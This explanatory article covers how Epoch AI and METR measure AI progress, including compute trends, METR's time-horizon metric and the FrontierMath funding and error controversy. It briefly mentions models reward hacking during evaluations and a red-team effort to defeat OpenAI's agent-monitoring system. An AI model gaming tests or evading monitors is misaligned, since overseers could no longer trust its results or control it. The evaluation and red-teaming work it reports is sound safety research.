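# How Epoch AI and METR came to both track AI trends and build capability tests

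## The two organisations and the two kinds of measurement

Epoch AI and METR are nonprofit research groups that measure the progress of artificial intelligence (AI) and publish the results. Epoch AI started with a table of computing budgets and became known for its figures on the computing power behind AI models. METR started with tests for dangerous abilities, and its best-known product is a chart of the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, measured in human working time. Each has since taken up much of the other's kind of work, so both now track trends over years and build tests that supply the numbers.

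Epoch AI collects data on the inputs to AI, such as chips and data centres, runs its own tests of new models, and studies the likely economic effects. It traces its start to 2021, when volunteers began gathering figures on hundreds of machine-learning models. According to its *2022 impact report*, it was formally founded in April 2022, after the volunteers' paper on computing power had done well. Its founding announcement named seven founders, with Jaime Sevilla as director. The group planned to analyse trends in machine learning and to build statistical models to forecast when AI might change society as much as the industrial revolution did. The announcement contained no plan to write tests for models. By 2025, when Sevilla explained the group's priorities in *What is Epoch?*, it was also building tests and evaluating models independently. A single November issue of its newsletter, *The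 Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), covered chip imports by country, a record capability score for the model Claude Fable 5.2, and an experiment in which a freely downloadable model broke into six versions of the Firefox browser.

METR (pronounced "meter", short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out many-step work on a computer with little supervision. It says the question behind its work is whether the developers of the most advanced agents are on track to lose control of them. METR began in 2022 as ARC Evals, a team that former OpenAI researcher Beth Barnes started inside the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. On 1 August 2023, Barnes posted the team's report on language-model agents and realistic autonomous tasks, according to *METR (org)*, an index of posts about the group on the forum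 LessWrong. The team announced its plan to leave the Center on 19 September 2023 and its new name on 4 December, according to METR's *Updates* page. Today METR tests models before their release and also examines the companies that make them. In October 2026, for instance, it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents.

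### Measuring a trend

To measure a trend, a researcher records one quantity for many systems from different dates, puts the values on one scale and fits a line. Much of the difficulty is getting comparable values. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) uses training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). An operation in 1960 counts the same as one in 2022, so the paper's chart can run from tens of thousands of FLOP in the 1950s to almost 10²⁴ in the 2020s.

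On an ordinary chart with that range, nearly every point would lie along the bottom. Researchers therefore use a logarithmic scale, on which each equal step up the axis multiplies the quantity by ten. Growth at a constant percentage rate then appears as a straight line, and researchers can use its slope to find the doubling time, which is how long the quantity takes to double.

If the fitted line passes through 10²⁰ FLOP at the start of 2016 and 10²³ FLOP at the start of 2021, it rises a thousandfold in 60 months. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings (2¹⁰ = 1,024), so the doubling time is about six months.

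The same calculation works for any slope. A doubling raises the base-ten logarithm by about 0.301, so

doubling time in years = 0.301 ÷ slope in powers of ten per year.

In the example, the slope is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6, which gives a doubling time of six months. Sevilla and colleagues reported this slope for models of ordinary size between 2010 and 2022, with a doubling time of 5.7 months. The two times differ slightly because the slope is rounded.

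Their uncertainty range for that doubling time ran from 4.3 to 9.0 months. Compounded over five years, the short end means growth of about 16,000-fold and the long end about 100-fold. The fit also gives no reason for the growth to continue, so anyone who extends the line into the future needs a reason from elsewhere, such as what companies can afford to spend.

### Evaluating a model

Someone who builds an evaluation devises tasks to find out what one model can do today. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. A capability evaluation is the broader procedure for finding out what a model can do, including the choice of tasks, the set-up, the attempts to draw out the model's best performance, and the interpretation of the results. People often use the two terms interchangeably, but a benchmark score can mislead if the rest of the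 procedure is poor. For example, a model may fail a task it could otherwise do because the testers gave it the wrong tools.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the work involved in testing a model. Staff first connect the model to a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages its exchanges with them. They try the model on a small development set of tasks, choose a scaffold that suits it, and fix failures unrelated to ability. Then they run the model on a separate, larger set of test tasks, with six independent runs per task and about 1,000 runs in all.

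Staff then check the scores for reward hacks, which are runs where the model earned points without doing the task as intended. Several people review each suspicious case. Staff also check whether the model was given enough tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. The runs should take about a day, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks because the infrastructure breaks or the tasks need repair.

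Even a sound score, such as 60 of 100 tasks solved, can be hard to interpret because its significance depends on the tasks. One remedy is a human baseline, a record of how well and how fast people with relevant skill do the same tasks as the models. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of its tasks. They generally get the same instructions as the AI agents. For each task, METR takes the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which reduces the effect of one very slow attempt. For example, times of one hour and four hours give two hours, whereas an ordinary average would give two and a half. METR thinks its figures probably overstate how long an expert needs, because contractors lack the background knowledge of someone who does similar work every day.

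Human working time also serves as a unit of ability, much as the FLOP does for computing power. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model would complete with 50% probability (or another stated probability). A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, and a model may finish them much faster than a person would. Researchers can use this unit to plot models from different years on one logarithmic chart.

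### Why each activity needs the other

Training compute has no upper limit, so a chart can track it for 70 years using the same measure. A benchmark, however, can saturate, meaning that the leading models score so close to its ceiling that it no longer distinguishes them. If the two best models solve 97 and 98 of 100 tasks, their ranking depends on a single task, which might be faulty. Tasks that are too hard don't reveal a trend either, because every model scores zero. Measuring a trend in ability therefore requires tasks that range from very easy to very hard, and someone has to keep adding hard ones.

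METR has needed new tasks at both the short and long ends of its chart. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, combined two existing task collections with 66 new, shorter tasks. The short tasks were needed because the earliest models on the chart, from 2019, could do only work that takes a person seconds. By May 2026, the difficulty was with long tasks, and METR added a notice to the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. In November it released an update with tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original collection, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

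Epoch AI faces the same difficulty with its own tests. In the Epoch AI podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Greg Burnham and Tom Adamczewski of its benchmarking staff discussed why saturation is less alarming than it seems and how AI can speed up the writing of new benchmarks. But new benchmarks do not by themselves continue an old trend, because 40% on a new test and 90% on an old one are not on the same scale. Epoch AI addresses this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses results from several benchmarks to estimate a single capability score for each model.

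Capability tests also depend on trend data to predict when models will reach a given level. Suppose a model succeeds half the time at five-hour tasks, roughly as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did at the end of 2025, and a government wants stronger safeguards in place before any model reaches 40 hours, a working week. The test result shows that the model is below the threshold, but estimating when models will reach it requires a rate of improvement. Going from five hours to 40 takes three doublings. At seven months per doubling, the pace that *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found for the years since 2019, that would take 21 months. At about 4.3 months per doubling, METR's January 2026 estimate of the pace since 2023, it would take about 13 months.

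Noisy tests affect the result of this arithmetic fairly little. METR (2026), in a note on the limits of the time horizon, put the usual error at about a factor of two in each direction. A factor of two is one doubling, so an error of that size in the starting figure moves the forecast date by only one doubling time. An error in the pace matters more because it accumulates with every doubling.

Both weaknesses appeared in a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recounted that she made her predictions for the year in January, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. The long-run pace, a little under two doublings a year, implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. She allowed for a recent speed-up and guessed 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. Then Claude Opus 4.6,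 released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, was measured at about 12 hours. Cotra concluded that she had been much too conservative.

But the tests had nearly saturated, and the 95% confidence interval for the new model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower end would mean almost no gain over the previous record, while the upper end is well past her 80th percentile for December. Cotra explained that this was partly because the collection has few very long tasks, and the human times for those tasks are more often guesses than measurements. The best models now needed testing on tasks of that length.

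### Timeline

By 2026 the two groups were sharing data and work. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* presents METR's measure on Epoch AI's site. Rein's *MirrorCode* (2026) announced early results from a benchmark of long coding tasks that METR had funded and developed jointly with Epoch AI, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported its full launch in June. Two METR reports followed in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined AI R&D acceleration, which is faster AI progress caused by AI systems doing part of AI research and development. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) tested publicly available models for abilities relevant to that acceleration.

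| Date | Group | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Epoch AI | Volunteers begin collecting data on machine-learning models |
| Early 2022 | Epoch AI | Sevilla and colleagues publish their study of training compute |
| April 2022 | Epoch AI | The volunteers found the organisation |
| 2022 | METR | Beth Barnes starts ARC Evals inside the Alignment Research Center |
| March 2023 | METR | OpenAI discloses that the Alignment Research Center tested GPT-4 for dangerous abilities |
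| August 2023 | METR | ARC Evals reports on agents and realistic autonomous tasks |
| December 2023 | METR | ARC Evals becomes independent under the name METR |
| November 2024 | Epoch AI | FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that OpenAI commissioned, appears |
| March 2025 | METR | The time-horizon paper appears |
| By June 2025 | Epoch AI | A public dashboard shows benchmark results for many models |
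| April 2026 | Both | Preliminary MirrorCode results |
| June 2026 | Both | Full launch of MirrorCode |
| 5 November 2026 | METR | Assessment of AI R&D acceleration at Anthropic |
| 9 November 2026 | Epoch AI | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2, which sets a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index |
| 20 November 2026 | METR | Kinniment and colleagues publish the update on public models |

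## Epoch AI's database of training compute

Epoch AI's records began with parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. In a forum post, Sevilla asked for volunteers to spend an hour a week entering old machine-learning systems in a spreadsheet. The first goal was to record one system per year from 2000 to 2020 in each main field. In 2021 Sevilla, Pablo Villalobos and Juan Felipe Cerón released a dataset of 139 systems going back to 1952, which they believed was the largest public dataset of its kind. According to Epoch AI's *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning*, they chose parameters because earlier research had linked them to performance, and because papers usually report the number or give enough detail to work it out.

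A parameter count measures only a model's size, and developers can train two models of the same size on very different amounts of text. Training compute reflects both a model's size and how much it was trained. The group studied compute next, and published *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* in February 2022.

Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 "milestone" systems for the paper and plotted 121 of them. A system qualified if it had major historical influence, improved significantly on the best results of its day, or had more than 1,000 citations. The group used its own judgement for new papers, which had not had time to gather citations. OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) had found a doubling time of 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, but from only about 15 systems. With the larger sample, Sevilla and colleagues got a figure closer to six months.

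"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" divides the history of training compute into three eras. Until about 2010, training compute grew roughly in line with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Growth then sped up with deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. From late 2015, starting with DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, large companies began training a separate group of models that used at least ten times as much compute as other models from the same time.

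Epoch AI has kept the records going and now lists more than 3,200 systems. It currently estimates that the training compute of notable models has grown 4.7 times a year since 2010, based on a line fitted to 428 systems, although the headline figure on the same page is 4.4. For the leading language models since 2020, its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives five times a year. The table converts the 4.7 and both current ranges into months.

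| Source | Models | Number | Doubling time | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sevilla and colleagues | All, 1952 to 2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0 to 29.3 |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Ordinary size, 2010 to 2022 | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3 to 9.0 |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Large-scale, September 2015 to 2022 | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17.1 |
| Epoch AI | Notable, since 2010 | 428 | 5.4 months | 5.0 to 5.7 |
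| Epoch AI | Leading language models, since 2020 | Not given | 5.2 months | 4.6 to 6.0 |

Later data have fit the six-month figure well, but not the slower growth of the large-scale models. A doubling time of 9.9 months means growth of about 67-fold over five years, whereas growth of five times a year means more than 3,000-fold. The two groups of models differ, since the earlier one included game-playing programs, but Sevilla and colleagues had doubts about the third era from the start. They had picked its models by intuition and justified the choice afterwards with a statistical threshold, and they warned that the apparent slowdown might be noise.

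*The Economist*, Our World in Data and the OECD featured the work, according to Epoch AI's launch announcement. The paper's six authors worked at universities and research centres in Britain, Germany, Spain and the United States. All six founded Epoch AI that April, along with Edu Roldán, a software developer. Epoch AI said they wanted to do more research of this kind.

### How to estimate training compute

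Developers often leave training compute out of their papers, so Epoch AI has to estimate it. One method is to count the operations. In training, a model handles each token in two stages. In the forward pass it makes a prediction, and each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. In the backward pass, the training software works out how to change the parameters to make the error smaller. For each layer of the network it calculates how the error depends on the layer's parameters and how it depends on the layer's inputs. Each of these calculations costs about as much as the forward pass, which adds another 4 FLOP. The total is 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

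training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

If the developer runs through the same text twice, the tokens count twice.

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* uses the Transformer as an example. Google researchers introduced this network design in 2017, and it has since become the standard one for language models. The largest version had 213 million parameters. Its developers trained it for 300,000 steps on batches of 25,000 tokens, which makes 7.5 billion tokens. The formula gives

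6 × 213 million × 7.5 billion ≈ 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

Epoch AI does its own calculation for the network, layer by layer. It gets 3.1 × 10⁸ FLOP per token for the forward pass, triples that to include the backward pass, and multiplies by the number of tokens to get about 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

Most of the gap arises because about 61 million of the parameters are in embedding tables, where the model looks up the numbers that represent a token and does no arithmetic. Without those parameters, the short formula gives 6.8 × 10¹⁸. Epoch AI's list of models has a slightly different figure, 7.4 × 10¹⁸. The difference is too small to see on a chart that covers more than twenty powers of ten.

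Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the short formula should count only the active part of the network.

The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × running time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical top speed that the training run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other. For its image model ImageGPT, OpenAI reported roughly 2,500 days of work on Nvidia V100 chips, counting each chip's days separately. A V100 can perform 125 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format, which Epoch AI assumed OpenAI had used. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so at 30% utilisation the estimate is

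2,500 × 86,400 × 125 × 10¹² × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has the details, because the hardware method usually requires guessing the utilisation. When it tried both methods on a few models, the results differed by no more than a factor of 1.7. This suggests the arithmetic is sound, but Epoch AI could make the comparison only for models with unusually good documentation.

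### Sources of error

The assumptions matter more when documentation is poor. For the 2022 paper, Sevilla and colleagues often assumed 10% utilisation and guessed the type of chip from the year of publication. Epoch AI now considers 30 to 50% typical of large training runs. At 10%, the ImageGPT estimate would fall from 8.1 × 10²¹ to 2.7 × 10²¹. For the medical model MedBERT, which its developers trained for a week on one V100, Epoch AI estimates that missing details about the arithmetic, such as the number format, could change the result by a factor of four.

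Epoch AI therefore labels each record with one of three levels of confidence. "Confident" means the true value should lie within a factor of 3 of the estimate, with 90% probability. "Likely" means a factor of 10 and "speculative" a factor of 31. Epoch AI labels GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, "speculative" because it had to rely on secondhand reports about the model's hardware and training time. Its estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a factor of 31 in each direction gives a range from 6.8 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶. The low end is about twice the figure for GPT-3, and the high end is more than the estimate for Grok 4, the largest training run on Epoch AI's list. The compute estimate may be more certain than this range suggests, since the label describes whichever is least certain of the entries for compute, parameters and dataset size.

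Estimates sometimes differ by even more. Alex Lyzhov argued in 2021 that growth in compute had stalled, partly because GPT-3 had needed only 1.5 times as much as AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo. Epoch AI currently lists GPT-3 at 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP and AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰, a ratio of nearly 480. One possible reason is that the estimates include different things, since AlphaGo Zero also used compute to play the games it learned from. Anyone comparing two models should check how each figure was estimated.

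Trend lines are more robust because random errors largely cancel out across 428 points. A shared error can still tilt the line if it changes over time. Suppose that real utilisation rose from 10% to 40% over ten years while researchers assumed a constant rate. They would miss a fourfold increase, or about 15% a year, and estimated growth of 4.7 times a year would really be about 5.4 times. That error would be noticeable but wouldn't change the overall picture. There are few data to check for it. When Epoch AI broke the growth in compute into its components, only 22 of the models had utilisation estimates, and these showed a slight upward trend.

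The database also deliberately excludes compute used in trial runs, mainly because developers seldom report it. It covers the training of the final model and of any earlier model that the developer built on. Developing a model therefore takes more compute than its entry shows, by an amount that outsiders usually can't estimate.

### What compute data cannot show

Even a perfect record of training compute would not show what a model can do, because that also depends on the quality of the training data, the design of the network, and how much computing the model does while it answers. GPT-3, from 2020, and gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025, have similar entries of 3.1 × 10²³ and 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP, but these figures are not enough to tell whether either model can fix a bug or prove a theorem.

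The last of these has become important with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI reports that the top score on its capability index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without this ability. The same page gives a single growth rate for training compute for the whole period since 2020, so the compute chart alone would not show this change.

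### Connecting compute to performance

Epoch AI began linking its compute data to model performance before it built its own test. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) examined how much of the improvement in language models came from better algorithms and how much from larger models and more data. They gathered results for more than 400 models from about 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves. Only 231 models had all the information the analysis required. They measured performance by loss, which is lower when a model is better at predicting the next token in a text. The texts came from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank, a collection long used for this purpose.

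The analysis started from a known formula for the loss of a model with N parameters that has trained on D tokens:

loss = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

E is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to the data. More parameters shrink the second term and more data shrink the third. To represent better algorithms, Ho and colleagues multiplied N and D by factors that grow exponentially with the publication date. A model from 2020 then counts as larger than one of the same size from 2015. (In their preferred version they left out E, which their data could not pin down.)

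Because compute is proportional to N × D, the growth rates of N and D add up. If algorithms double both the effective size of a model and the effective amount of data every 17 months, effective compute doubles every 8.5 months. This is close to what Ho and colleagues found. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). They tried about 90 versions of their statistical model, and the ten best gave a similar median of 7.8 months but a wider interval, from 1.5 to 17.6 months.

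Ho and colleagues still attributed most of the gains, 60 to 95%, to larger models and datasets, and 5 to 40% to algorithms. They divided the credit using Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. The ranges are wide partly because developers adopted new algorithms and larger budgets at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate. The method also cannot distinguish a better algorithm from better training data.

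If the halving time held from 2014 to 2023, algorithmic progress over that period was worth a 22,000-fold increase in compute. Ho and colleagues pointed out that they saw no gain of that size in their data, and that some innovations may help only at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) supports the second concern. It found that a decade of algorithmic progress may have been worth as little as a factor of 20 at 10¹⁶ FLOP, less than the gain from hardware. At the scale of 2023 models, 72% of the gain (on a logarithmic scale) came from replacing the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, with the Transformer. Ho and colleagues had credited the Transformer with only about 20%. If the later study is right, progress came in jumps, and researchers can't convert training compute into performance by applying the same correction every year.

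David Owen's *How Predictable is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* dealt with test scores instead of loss. Epoch AI bases one of its methods for estimating training compute on the study. For each benchmark, researchers fit an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose compute is known. Scores stay low for small models, rise steeply over a middle range and level off near the ceiling. If a company publishes a model's scores but not its compute, the researchers use the curves to estimate the compute from each score, then combine the estimates from many benchmarks.

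This method works best within one family of models. Across families, which differ in data and training methods, scores still rise with compute but are less predictable from it. The estimates are also less reliable at the flat ends of the curve, where a tiny difference in score can correspond to a huge difference in compute. Epoch AI warns against using these estimates to study how scores depend on compute, since that would be circular.

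Both lines of work need scores for many models on the same tests. Ho and colleagues complained that developers did not always use the same benchmark and that evaluation methods varied. They started to fill the gap by testing 25 models themselves, and running evaluations regularly was a small extension of that work. Epoch AI's *2024 Impact Report* listed the relation between new capabilities and compute among its reasons for benchmarking, along with holding the major AI companies accountable for the results they report.

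The case for writing new tests is weaker. Both studies needed only consistent scores on existing benchmarks, which Epoch AI could have collected without writing any questions. In its report, Epoch AI justified FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark that OpenAI sponsored, by saying that existing tests of reasoning were close to saturation and that models had often seen the questions in training.

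## FrontierMath, the benchmark Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians

*FrontierMath*, the post that announced the new benchmark, reported that by late 2024 leading models scored above 90% on both GSM-8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems) (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024). The models could have memorized some of the answers, because public tests and their answers are posted on websites that developers copy for training.

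Epoch AI responded by commissioning problems and keeping nearly all of them private. More than 60 mathematicians took part, including professors, question writers for the International Mathematical Olympiad, and winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Each problem had to be new and unpublished, and a typical one would take a specialist hours or days to solve.

The answer also had to be something a program could check, such as a whole number, a matrix or a formula, so nobody had to read and judge a model's reasoning. This excluded problems that call for a written proof, which is what research mathematicians mostly produce. To make guessing harder, the problem writers chose large or complicated answers, and reviewers checked that a solver who skipped the mathematics would have less than a 1% chance of being right.

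One of the public sample problems concerns the pairs (x, y) for which p(x) = p(y), where p is a polynomial of degree 19. Pairs with x = y always qualify, and they form a straight line. For most polynomials, the remaining pairs form a single curve that can't be split algebraically. The solver has to find a polynomial for which the whole set splits into at least three pieces, not all of them straight lines. The polynomial must have real coefficients and only odd powers of x, starting with x¹⁹ and ending with −19x. The answer is p(19).

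A rescaled Chebyshev polynomial, a type familiar from trigonometry, meets all these conditions. It satisfies

p(t + 1/t) = t¹⁹ + 1/t¹⁹,

and its set of pairs consists of one straight line and nine ellipses. Once a solver has recognised this, the rest is arithmetic. The solver starts with 2 and 19, and gets each further number by multiplying the latest one by 19 and subtracting the one before it:

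2, 19, 359, 6,802, 128,879, …

The 19th number after the 2 is p(19) = 1,876,572,071,974,094,803,391,179.

Nobody would guess the 25-digit answer by luck. But the program checks only the number, so a solver who tries a Chebyshev polynomial on a hunch and stops there gets the same mark as one who proves that no other polynomial fits.

Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty. Epoch AI then arranged second reviews of a random sample and found errors in about 1 problem in 20. Besiroglu and colleagues compared this to the error rate of ImageNet, a collection of labelled images, and promised more reviews and larger rewards for reporting mistakes. The 1-in-20 estimate later turned out to be far too low.

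The core set grew to 300 problems in three tiers. Tier 1 is close to hard undergraduate work and olympiad questions, although solvers may need more advanced tools. Tier 2 is at graduate level, and Tier 3 resembles the exploratory problems that students meet early in a doctorate.

For the launch, Epoch AI tested six models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It gave them plenty of time and let them write and run Python code, but none solved more than 2% of the problems. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist who had looked at some of the harder ones, called them "extremely challenging". He thought the only way to solve them in the near term, without a real expert in the area, was for someone like a graduate student to work with AI and algebra software.

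### The o3 score

About six weeks after FrontierMath's launch, on 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced a reasoning model called o3 and gave its FrontierMath score as about 25%, which exceeded the launch figures. The LessWrong post *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* called this score the highlight of the announcement. When OpenAI released o3 the following April, Epoch AI ran its own test and got about 10%.

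Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible reasons for such gaps. OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold or let the model use more computing power while answering. OpenAI also tested on the 180 problems in the November 2024 version, whereas Epoch AI used 290 from the February 2025 version.

The selection is unlikely to explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems means about 45 correct answers. Even if o3 had failed every problem that Epoch AI added later, it would still have scored about 15% (45 out of 290).

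Computing effort is a better candidate explanation, because OpenAI's announcement gave two scores for o3, one of at most 10% and the other of at least 25%. A member of Epoch AI's team pointed this out in a comment on the post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*. The announcement of the smaller o3-mini had the same pattern, and Epoch AI's own result for that model, at its "high" setting, was 11%. The commenter didn't know what produced the higher scores but suggested some mixture of extreme computing, tools, scaffolding and majority voting, where the model answers many times and submits its most common answer. On this reading, Epoch AI's 10% for the released o3 roughly matches OpenAI's lower figure, and the 25% came from a set-up that ordinary users never had.

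The number of attempts alone can change a score noticeably. When Epoch AI later tested GPT-5 Pro on 48 very hard problems, the model solved six in one run, but two runs together solved eight, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4*. The token budget also affects scores, and Epoch AI raised its budget tenfold in November 2025 because models kept running out of tokens.

### Who paid, and who knew

The investor Nat Friedman funded a pilot of FrontierMath. Epoch AI then approached several possible funders before reaching an agreement with OpenAI, which provided money and technical advice. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms. OpenAI commissioned and owned the 300 core problems, and had access to them and their solutions. Epoch AI could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission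 to show the problems to anyone else, including rivals of OpenAI such as Google.

Epoch AI also needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly as the sponsor. It asked before the November launch and received permission only shortly before the o3 announcement in December. It then updated the paper and announced the partnership, but didn't mention that OpenAI owned the problems and could see the solutions.

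The agreement didn't stop Epoch AI from telling the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was the sponsor, but many of them didn't know. Epoch AI had paid the mathematicians roughly $300 to $1,000 to contribute problems, according to *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle*.

The matter became public on 18 January 2025, when a LessWrong user called meemi posted *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Meemi believed that even some of the paper's named authors had not known about the funding. According to the post, most contributors thought the questions and answers would stay fully private and that only Epoch AI would run the test. Meemi had also heard second-hand that OpenAI had the problems and answers and used them for validation, which means checking how well a model in development is doing.

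Mathematicians were discussing the affair within days. On 26 January, a discussion in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025) linked to an essay on the affair by Michael Harris and a post by Kevin Buzzard describing his own benchmark. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. One participant suggested that the community design open tests without confidentiality agreements.

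By then Epoch AI had published its explanation. It conceded that its communication with contributors should have been "more systematic and transparent", and promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part. It also said it was contacting existing contributors individually.

The critics also worried about the score itself. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, but a commenter on *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* argued that it could still gain a significant advantage from them. For example, OpenAI could have used the problems to validate a process reward model, a second model that grades each step of another model's reasoning. A company could also train ten versions of a model and keep the one that does best on FrontierMath. That version's score would tend to be too high even though the company never trained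 on the problems. Neither the post nor the comment offered evidence that OpenAI had done anything like this.

Epoch AI's main remedy was a holdout set of about 50 problems. OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions, so Epoch AI could compare a model's results on these problems and on the rest. Epoch AI was still finalising the set when it published its explanation, so the set came too late to check o3's December score.

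Results for a later model give some idea of how much the access helped. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* separates the scores of GPT-5.4 Pro, a 2026 OpenAI model, by what OpenAI could see. The scores include Tier 4, a set of harder problems from 2025 for which Epoch AI withholds the questions as well as the solutions.

| Problems | Number | Does OpenAI have the solutions? | GPT-5.4 Pro's score |
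|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3, shared | 237 | Yes | 52% |
| Tiers 1–3, held back | 53 | No | 42% |
| Tier 4, shared | 28 | Yes | 25% |
| Tier 4, held back | 20 | No | 55% |

If OpenAI had benefited from the solutions, the model should have done better on the shared problems than on those held back. It did ten points better on the shared problems in Tiers 1–3 but much worse on them in Tier 4. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. GPT-5 Pro also did worse on the shared problems in Tier 4, where five of the eight problems it solved were among the 20 held back.

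However, the comparison would miss a small advantage. With only 53 problems held back in Tiers 1–3, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to about 15 points in either direction. The result suggests only that OpenAI's access did not give these two models a large advantage. Nobody outside OpenAI can run the same check on the o3 result from December 2024.

Epoch AI's pages on FrontierMath now carry a notice about OpenAI's funding of the benchmark and access to it. The group has made similar disclosures about other companies. When xAI paid for a test of its Grok 4 model in July 2025 and supplied computing credits, Epoch AI disclosed both and said it had signed no confidentiality agreement.

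### Tier 4 and the faulty answers

OpenAI had also commissioned harder problems, which became Tier 4. This tier had 50 problems, two of them public. The contributors, mostly professors and postdoctoral researchers, each spent several weeks on a short research project in their own field and condensed the result into one problem with a checkable answer. Epoch AI published the first Tier 4 results in July 2025.

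The best score at launch was about 5%. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports that all the models together had solved only three problems, and that even those solutions relied on correct assumptions that the models had not properly justified. Epoch AI suggested on its page that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

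| Model | Version of Tier 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, July 2025 | Original | About 5% |
| GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Original | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Revised | 83.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Revised | 90.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Revised | 97.6% |

The biggest jump in the table, from 38% to 83%, comes where the version changes, partly because errors in the test were fixed. OpenAI had noticed during testing, through the access that had caused the dispute, that FrontierMath contained more errors than expected. Epoch AI then began an independent audit, using GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to look for suspicious problems, which mathematicians checked one by one.

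On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags seemed valid. Epoch AI released a corrected version on 12 June, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch AI corrected 123 problems and removed 5 in Tiers 1–3, leaving 295. It corrected 12 and removed 7 in Tier 4, leaving 43, for a total of 338 problems across all tiers.

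The audit found about eight times as many errors as the original estimate of 1 in 20 implied. One likely reason is that reviewers rarely have the days it can take to solve such a problem from scratch, and a reviewer who follows the author's solution can repeat the author's mistake. Models don't have this time limit, and by 2026 they were good enough that when several of them agreed on an answer that differed from the official one, the official answer was worth rechecking.

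Errors had already affected published scores. In January 2026, Epoch AI found a fault in the grading program for one Tier 4 problem and found that five versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 models had answered it correctly. The statement of a second problem was wrong. Epoch AI tested the corrected problem on every model that had scored above 10% on Tier 4, and two versions of GPT-5.2 answered it correctly.

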